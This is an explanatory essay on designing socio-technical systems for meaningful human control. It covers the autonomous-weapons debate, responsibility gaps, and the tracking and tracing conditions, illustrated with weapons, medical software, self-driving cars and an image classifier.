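# Designing socio-technical systems for meaningful human control

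## Why is it not enough to keep a person in the decision process?

Meaningful human control is the control people need over an automated system to prevent unwanted outcomes and to be fairly held responsible for what the system does. The term comes from diplomacy over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. Philosophers and engineers, including a group at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, have since applied it to self-driving cars, medical software and other systems that act with little supervision. A common response to worries about such systems is to keep a person "in the loop", so that nothing happens until someone approves it. A simple case shows why this is not enough.

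*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a working paper for a Washington think tank, describes a person who sits in a room and has to press a button every time a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon. The person fires every shot on purpose, but has no information about the target or what the shot will do. They therefore have no grounds for ever holding back, and wiring the bulb directly to the trigger would produce the same shots.

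A person can control a weapon while far from the target and reliant on machines. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range acts entirely on data from sensors and computers, and a computer then steers the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still count the pilot as in control, because the pilot combines the data with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, and judges whether the attack is lawful. They also point to defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles too fast for anyone to approve each shot. At least 30 countries had such systems when they wrote. People control them by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch the system on, and supervising it while it runs. If Horowitz and Scharre are right about these cases, a human button press for each shot is neither sufficient for control nor always necessary.

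### A phrase without a definition

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate with Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013). Article 36, a British campaign group concerned with harm from weapons, was responding to its own government. A month earlier, a minister had told the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be legal provided the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the laws of war. The two statements are compatible if "human control" means very little. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out almost nothing.

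This is why the term includes the word "meaningful". The group wrote that control over an individual attack is meaningful only if the operator and the planners have adequate information about the target area, why an object has been identified as a target, and the likely effects of the attack. A person must also take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

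The idea spread quickly. In May 2014 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, held their first meeting on autonomous weapons. Delegations from 87 countries attended, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*, and Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported requiring human control over individual attacks.

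*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), found that meaningful human control appealed intuitively to many parties, although nobody had defined it precisely. Two governments could therefore endorse the phrase and build very different weapons. People used it without specifying whether they meant control over the weapon as a whole, over its critical functions, such as selecting and attacking targets, or over each attack. Some took it to require a human operator who makes every critical decision. Others thought good design could provide the control, as long as the system worked reliably and predictably.

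Horowitz and Scharre worried that "meaningful human control" would become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase that appears to settle the matter but moves the argument to what "meaningful" means. They also objected to some attempts to define it. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an expert group, had demanded that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means to abort the attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, and that a person who throws a rock cannot call it back. Because almost no weapon in history has met this standard, it cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomy.

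Article 36 (2016) answered the charge of vagueness in a background paper for a later meeting under the same treaty. The group derived its requirement from two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second, a variant of the light-bulb case, is that a human who presses "fire" when a computer gives the cue, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Together these premises establish that there must be some human control and that it must be substantial. Article 36 argued that states should negotiate how much is enough, and that replacing "meaningful" with "appropriate" or "effective" would leave them with the same question. UNIDIR had already noted that humanitarian law uses other terms that no treaty defines, such as "unnecessary suffering".

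This is a reasonable defence of a diplomatic formula, but it gives little help to an engineer who has to decide what the operator's screen shows or how many seconds the operator gets to respond. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) distinguish the *principle* of meaningful human control, which was already widely accepted, from the *problem*, which is that policy-makers and designers lack a detailed theory of what the phrase means and so cannot tell which regulations and design guidelines follow from it.

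### What the phrase is meant to capture

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give three reasons why keeping a person in the decision process is not enough. The simplest is that a person can be present without being in control. Someone at the console may be able to influence one part of a process but not other parts that matter more morally. For example, the person with the button may decide when a shot is fired but have no say in where it goes. Someone may also lack the information or options to use the influence they do have.

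Giving the operator a screen full of information and a veto would deal with the light-bulb case, but their next point is that even a substantial and intentional causal contribution may fall short of meaningful control. The operator may not have the psychological capacity to respond appropriately under the circumstances, or may be in no position to appreciate what the system can really do. For example, a supervisor who has watched a machine work flawlessly for hours might have two seconds to notice a fault and overrule it. The veto would work if the supervisor used it, but whether a normal human being can do so in that time depends on human psychology and can't be determined from the machine's technical design alone.

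Some forms of legal responsibility, such as liability to pay for damage, require only a fairly simple kind of causal control over events. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government may declare the commander responsible for whatever the weapon does, but the declaration does not give the commander the control that would make this responsibility fair. If the commander could neither foresee nor prevent what happened, a conviction would be unfair, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that it would be hard to obtain in court.

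These ideas also bear on an existing dispute among lawyers and ethicists. Peter Asaro, an early critic of autonomous weapons, held that a human must decide on each individual attack close to the time it happens. Roorda, writing about NATO, thought that commanders keep enough control if they follow the alliance's existing procedures for choosing targets and weapons, even if no operator is involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the person in control need not be near the event in space or time. But they disagree that existing procedures are enough, because a commander who is required to assess a complicated autonomous weapon before using it may still be unable to do so. In their view, people elsewhere in the chain can also exercise control, and having a person at the end of it does not guarantee control.

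### Responsibility gaps

The worry about fair blame is older than the weapons debate. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) observed that people traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for the consequences of its operation, which presupposes that they can know and control what the machine will do. Matthias argued that neither can in principle predict the future behaviour of a machine that learns from its surroundings, so neither can fairly bear the responsibility. Society must then either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a *responsibility gap*, in which a system causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible.

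Some philosophers deny that these gaps are new, or that they are a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, accept the worry but find Matthias's diagnosis too narrow, because learning machines are not the only source of the gaps. Companies and bureaucracies have long caused harms to which many people each contributed a little, so that no individual is clearly to blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. "Responsibility" also covers several different things, any of which can be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four, and illustrate them with examples from driving, medicine, welfare administration and engineering.

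A hypothetical case can illustrate all four. Suppose a public hospital buys diagnostic software that a private company trained on old scans. The software rates a patient's scan as harmless, the doctor accepts the rating, and the patient turns out to have had a tumour that was treatable at the time.

*Culpability* is blame for wrongdoing, and it depends on intention, knowledge or control. Here everyone has a reasonable excuse. The doctor could not have known that the software fails on this kind of scan, the developers tested it on the data they had, and the hospital's buyers relied on those tests. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this matters because people who can count on an excuse have less incentive to prevent the next error, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. They add that those harmed have no legitimate target for their anger, which can encourage scapegoating.

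*Moral accountability* is the ordinary duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people. The patient asks the doctor why she sent him home. She can report what the software indicated, but if it relies on deep learning, she cannot tell how it distinguishes a harmless scan from a dangerous one, and its designers largely cannot either. This gap would exist even if the diagnosis had been correct, because she would still be unable to explain it.

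*Public accountability* applies to people who hold a public function. Under the definition that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take from the political scientist Mark Bovens, an official must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the official may face consequences. Suppose a parliamentary committee asks the hospital's directors why the software missed the tumour. Programmers and data analysts made the choices that matter, and they work for a company that answers to no electorate and may prefer to keep its methods secret. Virginia Eubanks documented a similar problem in American welfare administration, where private contractors could not or would not explain failures in the systems they supplied.

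*Active responsibility* is the forward-looking duty to promote shared goals and prevent harm. It can fail in two ways. The manager of the software company may not see her obligation because she sincerely believes that faster diagnosis benefits the public and that any ill effects are somebody else's business. The doctor may know that she ought to check the software's output and still not do it, because nobody has trained her to or because her superiors want the waiting list shorter. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci believed that nobody had yet described this gap as such.

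These distinctions are useful for judging proposed remedies. Software that displays the grounds for its output might help the doctor answer her patient. It does much less to close the gap in culpability if only specialists can understand the explanation, and only weeks after the event, because nobody could have used it to foresee the error. Blame also does not always require an explainable machine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a military commander who deploys a system knowing it is unpredictable can fairly be blamed for that decision. A compensation fund that pays without proof of fault would help the patient, but the company, the hospital and the doctor could continue without changing anything. These arguments are conceptual and supported by examples, so they do not establish how often any of the gaps occurs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci leave it to later empirical work to find out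 which gaps arise with which systems.

### The whole arrangement as the thing to design

Almost everything that went wrong in the hospital went wrong outside the software. A better algorithm would not fix the missing training, the supplier's secrecy or the pressure of the waiting list. In the Delft account, the unit of design is therefore the *socio-technical system*, which is a device together with the people, physical environment, rules and organisations it works within.

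In March 2018 an Uber test car, driving in automated mode with a human operator on board, struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors charged the operator. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this relies on too simple a view of control, on which it is enough that she was in a position to intervene and the car would have responded to her. Uber had chosen to test features on a public road before they were safe, to speed up their development, and Arizona's authorities had created the opportunity because they wanted to attract technology companies. The car's behaviour depended on those plans as well as on the operator's attention, and redesigning the car and the operator's seat would not change the plans.

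Considering the whole socio-technical system also gives designers more options. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if road planners give it a lane that cyclists do not use. Training and licensing can change what drivers are able to do when they have to intervene. The device itself does not have to understand moral values, because people elsewhere in the system can. However, someone has to judge where the system's boundary lies. The definition of a socio-technical system does not settle whether the analysis of the Tempe crash should stop at the operator, the company or the state government.

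The Delft philosophers describe control over such an arrangement in terms of *reasons*, considerations that count for or against an action. A child standing in the road is a reason to brake. A moral reason is one that bears on right and wrong. The person in front of the light bulb obeys a signal without any reasons to weigh, so nothing that would count against firing can affect what the weapon does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, phrased as design requirements in the spirit of value sensitive design, a method for building human values into a technology during its development. *Tracking* requires the socio-technical system to align with the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour changes as those reasons and the relevant facts change. *Tracing* requires the system to align with human capacities, so that its behaviour can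 be traced back to at least one person who understands both the system's capabilities and their own responsibility for what it does.

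## What does it mean for a system to respond to human reasons?

The tracking condition derives from a theory of people's moral responsibility for their actions. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that the kind of control that makes someone morally responsible for an action is *guidance control*. It requires that the process leading to the action be moderately responsive to reasons and be the agent's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based tracking on responsiveness and tracing on ownership.

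Fischer and Ravizza use "mechanism" to mean the process that actually produces an action, such as ordinary deliberation or a craving. A mechanism is *reason-responsive* if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, the person would recognise strong reasons to act or hold back, and would act on them. A man with agoraphobia, a severe fear of going outside, might see someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He agrees that he ought to help, but his fear makes it extremely difficult, and he stays indoors. The fear is in his own mind and causes his behaviour, but it bypasses his judgement about what to do.

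Whether a mechanism is responsive depends on what it would do in situations that may never arise and that the person may be unable to bring about. Responsiveness is still a property the mechanism has now, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

It also matters what counts as a reason. A drug addict acts on reasons in a sense, since he wants a high and believes the drug will give him one. Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that he lacks control because he cannot respond to the considerations that really count in favour of stopping, such as the prospect of a better life. If acting on desires and beliefs were enough, the addict would count as reason-responsive.

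Recognising reasons and acting on them are separate abilities, and Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for the first. As Veluwenkamp summarises their test, the mechanism must lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances, but it need only lead them to act on some reasons in some circumstances. There is a good case for the lower standard for acting, because people often know what they should do but fail to do it out of laziness or greed, and others still blame them. If responsibility required people to act on nearly every reason they recognise, weakness of will would excuse them.

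This leniency is a problem in the case of the agoraphobic, however. Suppose he would run outside if his house were on fire. He would then act on a reason to leave in at least one circumstance, so the theory may imply that he is responsible for staying in. The philosopher Alfred Mele objected to the theory with a case of an extreme agoraphobic, and *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) modifies the theory in response.

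A lenient standard would be of little use for machines. People can blame a driver who sees a child in the road and chooses not to brake, but they can't blame a car that detects the child and doesn't brake. Braking for some other children wouldn't make that failure acceptable. Tracking therefore has to require that a system reliably recognize reasons and reliably act on them.

### From a mind to a machine

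Fischer and Ravizza are *compatibilists*. They think people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have a complete causal explanation in terms of genes, brains, upbringing and circumstances. Incompatibilists deny this. Some of them, called libertarians (unrelated to the political kind), think people are responsible because they have a special power to escape such causes. Others, called free will sceptics, think that nobody has this power and that nobody is ever morally responsible.

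Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven choose a compatibilist theory partly because of what these views imply about delegation. If responsibility depends on a special power that only humans have, it seems to disappear whenever a machine makes the decision. If the sceptics are right, nobody was responsible in the first place. Compatibilists already accept that responsible actions result from causal processes, so they have no reason to rule out a process that runs partly through software and can ask what conditions it must meet.

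Older compatibilists, such as Hobbes and Hume, set a standard that is too weak for this purpose. They held that an action is free if it results from the person's own desires and intentions and not from external force. The person who fires a weapon each time a light bulb goes on would meet this standard, because they press the button on purpose and nobody moves their hand. Modern compatibilists also require a capacity for rational control, which this person has no opportunity to use.

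Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in the general debate about compatibilism, and none of this shows that it is true. A libertarian could reply that a commander's free choice to deploy a weapon is enough to make the commander responsible for what it does. But the libertarian would still have to say when the choice makes the commander responsible and when the weapon's behaviour is too remote from anything the commander understood or wanted. The answer might closely resemble tracking and tracing.

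Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with mechanisms inside one person's mind. To extend their theory to machines, the Delft philosophers draw on an influential view in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind that thinking can extend beyond the brain. For example, someone with a poor memory might remember appointments partly with a notebook. If thinking can extend in this way, an automated system could be part of the mechanism through which people decide and act, and one could ask whether this larger mechanism is responsive to reasons.

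The argument probably doesn't need the controversial claim about minds. Whether a surgeon controls an operation depends partly on whether the instruments respond to what she is trying to do, regardless of where her mind ends. A more important difference is that Fischer and Ravizza's mechanism belongs to one person, whereas an automated system may involve many people with conflicting reasons.

### What tracking adds

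Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain responsiveness more precisely using the idea of tracking, which the philosopher Robert Nozick used to explain knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Philosophers had traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but that definition has well-known counterexamples. In one, a viewer is watching the Wimbledon final and leaves the room when Federer is about to beat Nadal. While she is away, it starts to rain, and the broadcaster switches to a recording of last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. She comes back, sees Federer serving at match point, turns the television off and concludes that he is this year's champion. Play then resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true and justified, but she doesn't know that he won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

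Nozick therefore requires more than a true belief. Let P be a statement and let B mean that the person believes P. Two further conditions must hold:

- If P were false, the person would not believe it: ¬P □→ ¬B.
- If P were true, the person would believe it: P □→ B.

The symbol ¬ means "not", and □→ means "if it were the case that..., then it would be the case that...", which philosophers call a subjunctive conditional. The ordinary "if-then" of logic is too weak here because it counts as true whenever its first part is false. "If Federer lost, the viewer does not believe that he won" would therefore be true simply because Federer didn't lose. Nozick's condition concerns what the viewer would have believed if Federer had lost.

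The same conditions apply to a device that people use to find out about the world. Let P be the statement that children are present at a military target, and replace B with R, meaning that the device reports children. The device tracks P if it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they weren't. A broken sensor that always shows an empty area fails to track P, even though it is correct whenever the area is empty, because it would show the same thing if children were there.

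Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track both the facts and the moral reasons of the people who use it, and to put those reasons into effect. Suppose the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, so the commander may have a legitimate reason to attack. The system has to represent this change in the facts, and if the commander's reasons change as a result, its behaviour has to change too. A system can meet one requirement without meeting the other. For example, a weapon could detect children perfectly and still fire, or it could follow a commander's instructions exactly but rely on false data.

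Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that to be under meaningful human control, a decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many models, devices or layers of software separate a human being from the final effects. The words "demonstrably and verifiably" rule out a system that happens to respond well but that nobody can check. The definition also rules out a system that efficiently achieves worthwhile goals without responding to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such a system to a person acting under the influence of drugs or a phobia, whose mind causes the behaviour without rationally controlling it.

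A system can meet the tracking condition and still be used wrongly. One example is a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because of the military advantage. On this account, the weapon still tracks human reasons, because it responds to the commander's reasons and to the features of the environment that she cares about. She is therefore in control and culpable. This is a plausible verdict about her, but it fits awkwardly with the word "moral" in the definition, because the reasons the weapon follows are bad ones. The verdict depends on which reasons count as relevant, and the definition leaves that open.

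### Why accuracy is not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracking with an example from Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), an image classifier trained to distinguish wolves from huskies. The classifier appeared to work well, but it was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs but not the husky photographs.

An invented example shows how misleading its success could be. Suppose that 475 of 500 photographed wolves are standing in snow and 25 on grass, while 475 of 500 huskies are on grass and 25 in snow. A program that ignores the animal and labels every snowy picture "wolf" and every grassy one "husky" gets 950 of the 1,000 right. Now suppose someone edits every photograph to replace snow with grass and grass with snow.

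| Photographs (invented numbers) | Wolves in snow | Wolves on grass | Huskies in snow | Huskies on grass | Snow detector correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
| Backgrounds swapped | 25 | 475 | 475 | 25 | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

The animals are the same, but accuracy falls from 95% to 5%. A second program that used the shape of the animal's head might get 90% right on both sets. Someone who compared the two programs only on the original photographs would choose the snow detector. Accuracy on familiar cases therefore doesn't show that a program is tracking the animal, since the program may be responding to something that usually appears alongside the animal.

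The result of applying Nozick's conditions here depends on which alternative situations one considers. If the animal in a picture of a wolf in snow had been a husky and the snow had stayed, the program would still have answered "wolf" and failed. But huskies in this collection are usually on grass, so one could argue that the background would probably have been grass, and the program would have been right. The Delft philosophers therefore require the correct answer in "a great variety of possible worlds", including both snow and green vegetation. The snow detector correctly fails this test, but only because somebody has already thought of varying the background.

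The swapped photographs are also better at revealing failure than at proving success. The second program passed one test but might still depend on the lighting or the camera angle. Even perfect recognition of wolves would satisfy only the factual half of tracking, because what people then do with the classifier might not reflect their reasons.

### How much responsiveness is enough?

Under the tracking condition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask a system to respond to the relevant reasons on a sufficient number of occasions, and what is sufficient depends on the context. The condition does not require a correct response in every conceivable situation, which no system could give. An automated car has to comply with all the traffic rules and with some of the unwritten conventions that road users rely on, but not with the laws of war or the norms for how carers treat patients. A service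 robot in healthcare should be more responsive to signs of distress than a similar robot in a shop.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that probabilistic systems can meet the condition, although Nozick's conditionals concern what *would* happen and so might seem to require a deterministic system. A machine-learning system may get the answer right only with a certain probability, but they think it qualifies if it responds to the world in a satisfactory way. They accept that people may have to set a "reasonable threshold" of reliability for a particular purpose.

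They don't give a formula, but one could write the factual half of the condition with thresholds as follows. For every kind of situation c in a specified range C:

- Pr(R | P, c) ≥ t
- Pr(¬R | ¬P, c) ≥ u

Here t is the minimum probability that the system reports P when P is true, and u is the minimum probability that it doesn't report P when P is false. t and u can differ because failing to notice a child is usually much worse than a false alarm. To use the formula, somebody has to choose C, t and u.

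The words "for every kind of situation" are needed because an average can hide a total failure in one kind of situation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car encounters 10,000 pedestrians, 10 of whom use wheelchairs, and detects everyone except those 10. It has detected 99.9% of pedestrians but has not responded at all to the reason to avoid hitting a person in a wheelchair. The number of encounters also matters, because a fleet that encounters a million pedestrians a day and detects 99.9% of them misses 1,000 people a day. A single percentage therefore can't settle whether a system tracks the relevant reasons.

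According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, designers first need to identify the relevant people and reasons, and the level of responsiveness that different circumstances call for. They do not name an authority that decides how much responsiveness is enough. They also acknowledge that people who accept the tracking condition may disagree about whether a particular system satisfies it, because they disagree about which norms and values the system should follow.

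This limits the use of tracking as a test, because two engineers could agree on every result and still reach opposite conclusions about whether a system is responsive enough. However, it would be unreasonable to expect a philosophical definition to give the right error rate for every machine, and the word "safe" has the same problem. The requirement that responsiveness be verifiable is also of some practical use, because nobody can verify that a system is sufficiently responsive until somebody has specified which situations count and how often it may fail. Developers who choose these thresholds after seeing the results have verified little, and those whose systems continue to learn would have to repeat the tests.

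### Can a machine respond to reasons it does not recognise?

One might object that the idea is confused because machines can't recognise reasons. A soldier's attempt to surrender is a reason not to shoot him, but recognising it requires understanding what his behaviour means. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, writes that tracking requires the system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them against each other and determine what to do on that basis. If a device had to do all of this by itself, tracking would seem to require an artificial moral agent.

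Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that the whole socio-technical system tracks human reasons. They do not require the device to have a general capacity for moral understanding. The system's behaviour must vary with the reasons, but people can recognise those reasons at any point in the process, such as a designer years in advance or an operator at the time.

A system can respond to a human reason without representing it. Lift doors, for example, reopen when something interrupts a beam of light. The lift has no concept of injury, but its engineers recognised that doors should not close on people, and they found a physical signal that usually indicates someone is in the way.

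This answer is correct but incomplete, because snow was also a signal that usually indicated a wolf. The difference is that a body in the doorway blocks the light for a reason that engineers understand and that holds in any building, while the link between wolves and snow was an accident of the photographs. Even so, the beam might miss a dog's lead that passes below it, with the dog inside the lift and its owner outside. If the engineers didn't anticipate this, somebody has to notice and have time to press a button. If nobody can, no part of the system, human or technical, recognises the reason.

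Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reached a similar conclusion about weapons in 2018, when they argued that existing robotic systems were likely to fail both halves of tracking. The robots could not follow the reasoning about necessity, discrimination and proportionality that international law requires, or adjust to the many morally relevant features of a battlefield. For example, a system would have to distinguish ordinary civilians from combatants and also from civilians who appear to have joined armed resistance. They concluded that a weapon that could start an attack without human supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. But they left open the possibility that future weapons might be, given technical and institutional advances and suitable limits on their use.

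Looking at the whole system also means that the same device can pass with one group of people and fail with another. In another of their examples, a cockpit gauge always shows 10% more fuel than there is in the tank. A crew that knows about the error can correct for it, so the gauge tracks the fuel level for them, but not for a new crew that doesn't know. The gauge is the same in both cases, so an engineer who tested only the gauge could not determine whether the system met the condition.

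Kozlovski has a different objection, which would apply even if the system recognised every relevant reason. Reasons can fail to single out one best option. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better than the other, and it would be strange to claim that they are exactly equal in value. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination* and thinks it is widespread.

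Suppose a hospital's software recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B. There may be strong reasons in favour of each patient, such as age, number of children and general health, but no common unit for comparing them. A programmer could assign each factor a weight and calculate a winner. Kozlovski worries that such weights may impose a precision that the reasons don't have. The software would then recommend A because of how somebody set the weights, even though the balance of reasons did not favour A.

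Even in such a case, tracking requires the software to exclude a patient whose body would reject the organ, and to change its output if B's condition suddenly becomes critical. But responsiveness to reasons can't by itself determine the choice between A and B. Designers could make the software withhold a recommendation and leave the choice to a doctor. Kozlovski notes that this could severely limit the software's usefulness if such cases are common, and calls for real-world examples and case studies to establish how common they are.

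## Whose reasons should a system respond to?

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, but it doesn't specify which people or reasons are relevant. A self-driving taxi could respond to a passenger who is in a hurry, a company that wants to save fuel, a cyclist who needs room, or a legislature that has set a speed limit. Even one passenger's reasons can conflict. In an example from Kozlovski, someone wants to be home in time for a football match but doesn't want the car to take sharp turns at high speed. According to Kozlovski, a primary challenge for the condition is determining whose reasons a system should track and how to resolve conflicts between them.

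### The proximity scale

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ordering reasons on a *proximity scale* by how closely they bear on a system's behaviour. The intention to brake now is very close to what a car does. A law on speeding is much further away, although it too affects when the car brakes.

The near end of the scale comes from traffic psychology, where John Michon divided driving into three tasks in 1985. *Operational* control is steering, braking and accelerating from moment to moment. *Tactical* manoeuvring includes overtaking, and *strategic* planning includes choosing a destination and route. Strategic choices constrain manoeuvres, which constrain operational control.

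Engineers can use Michon's scheme to describe a partly automated car as taking over the operational and tactical tasks and leaving strategy to the driver. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think the scheme sets too low a standard for control. A driver who has only chosen a destination would count as in control at the strategic level, even if she has no idea how the car will get there. The software would count as in control at the other two levels, although nobody can hold software responsible. The scheme also covers only the driver, so it leaves out the people who write traffic laws.

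The rest of the scale draws on the philosophy of action. Michael Bratman distinguished intentions about what to do now, usually called *proximal* intentions, from plans for later, or *distal* intentions. These plans help people coordinate their activities over time and with one another. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms are also reasons for action, because they structure people's plans much as plans structure their immediate intentions.

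| Reason | Michon's driving task | Term from philosophy | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake or steer right now | Operational | Proximal intention | Driver |
| Overtake the lorry ahead | Tactical | Between proximal and distal | Driver |
| Drive home this evening | Strategic | Distal intention, or plan | Driver or other user |
| Obey traffic law, help accident victims | None | Norm | Government, society |

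The scale is continuous, and only the relative order of reasons matters. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater may wait 14 minutes for it to turn, but the intention to steer is still the most proximal reason involved. More distal reasons are usually more complex, and they affect behaviour through simpler ones. A plan to go home, for example, leads to many separate turns and changes of speed.

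Several reasons can explain the same movement. A car may steer right because its driver intends to leave the motorway, but also because she plans to go home, wants an early night and hopes to do well at work the next day. A person can also have a distal reason without the proximal ones. For example, a train passenger plans to reach a city by noon but has no intentions about when the train should brake.

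An ordinary car responds almost perfectly to its driver's intention to brake, but if she falls asleep, it doesn't respond at all to her plan to arrive safely. A car that detected she was asleep and pulled over would respond better to her reasons, even though it would be more automated. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more meaningful human control. They find a similar gap between responding to a driver's intentions and responding to her plans in the design of the Tesla that crashed fatally in 2016.

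### Two rules for a car

An ordering doesn't determine what a system should do when reasons conflict. As an illustration, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give two rules that a highly automated car could follow:

1. The car may act on a reason as long as no more distal reason conflicts with it, and not otherwise.
2. Of the reasons that rule 1 allows, the car acts on the most proximal one.

They tell two stories about cars designed in this way. In one, Lucy is driving home on a foggy winter night. She is a little technophobic and prefers to steer by herself, which the car permits. Near a dark alley, the car starts to beep, cuts the engine and swerves gently around a wrecked car she hadn't seen. She then pulls over in a safe place to see what has happened.

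The driver's most proximal reason was her intention to keep driving straight, but rule 1 excluded it because it conflicted with her more distal plan to get home safely. The plan was then the most proximal reason still allowed, and the car acted on it by swerving. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that an automated system might have driven more safely throughout, but on their account this would count against her wish to drive herself only if someone's more distal reason, such as a government regulation, ruled out manual driving.

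This part of the story is less clear than it looks, because Lucy's plan to get home safely is already more distal than her wish to steer. If driving by hand in fog makes a crash slightly more likely, the two arguably conflict. Under Rule 1, two reasons either conflict or they don't, so somebody has to specify how much extra risk counts as a conflict, since Lucy could hardly ever drive by hand if any increase did.

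John comes to the same wreck with the autopilot on, listening to jazz after a long day at work. He knows he has a duty to stop and help, but he doesn't feel like it. When the car begins to pull over, he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The car disconnects the wheel and pedal, stops at the roadside with its hazard lights on and makes an emergency call. A voice tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help, and he gets out.

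John's intention to accelerate fitted his plan to go home, but both conflicted with the duty to rescue, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat as more distal. Rule 1 therefore excluded both, leaving only the duty. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio stress that they are not advocating cars like John's. They accept that, although these rules favour safety and social norms, a different policy could prioritise some proximal reasons and so leave the user more control.

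If a designer reversed the order, so that a car responded to a distal reason only if it didn't conflict with a more proximal one, John could drive away. His car could still place the emergency call, since the call wouldn't interfere with anything he was trying to do. But Lucy's car would follow her intention to go straight ahead and would hit the wreck, which she wants to avoid.

A better policy for users would put the driver's reasons ahead of other people's, and her considered plans ahead of her immediate intentions. Lucy's car would then swerve and John's would drive on. This policy needs information that the proximity scale doesn't contain. Both cars put a distal reason ahead of a proximal one, but Lucy's car overrides her for the sake of her own plan, whereas John's overrides him for the sake of strangers. Putting the driver first would also be indefensible in many other cases, such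 as when her considered plan is to race through a village.

### When a defeated reason still blocks another

The two rules also have a logical flaw if taken literally. Neither this objection nor the repair suggested below comes from a published source.

Suppose a driver is 100 km from a port at seven o'clock and plans to arrive by eight, when the last ferry leaves. The speed limit is 80 km/h all the way, so she can't legally arrive before 8:15. She would also like to stop for coffee for half an hour. That would conflict with arriving by eight even if she ignored the speed limit, because she would have to average 200 km/h and her car can't go faster than 180.

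Rule 1 excludes the plan to arrive by eight because it conflicts with the speed limit. It also excludes the coffee stop, which is compatible with the speed limit but conflicts with that plan, which is more distal. The car therefore skips the café to save time for the ferry, even though she will miss the ferry anyway because the car keeps to the speed limit.

| Reason, most distal first | Conflicts with | May the car act on it under the literal rule? | May it act on it under the repaired rule? |
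|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the speed limit | Nothing more distal | Yes | Yes |
| Arrive by eight | The speed limit | No | No |
| Stop for coffee | Arriving by eight | No | Yes |

The rule goes wrong because a defeated reason continues to block others. To repair it, the car can check the reasons in order, beginning with the most distal. It accepts a reason if it can act on that reason together with all those already accepted. Otherwise it discards the reason, which then has no further effect. The car then responds to the most proximal reason it has accepted. In this example, it accepts the speed limit, discards the plan and accepts the coffee stop. Under the repaired rule, Lucy's car still swerves and John's still stops.

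The repair doesn't permit every stop for coffee. If the driver were going to a dinner instead of a ferry, she would still have a reason to arrive as soon as she legally could. That reason is compatible with the speed limit, so the car would respond to it and not stop for coffee.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss how people can instruct AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Drawing on work by the logician John Horty, they treat reasons as defaults that hold unless something defeats them, so a new consideration can remove a conclusion that used to follow. The ferry example shows that a new consideration can also restore a conclusion. Without a speed limit, the driver would have to skip the coffee to catch the ferry. The speed limit defeats her plan to catch the ferry, so she can have the coffee.

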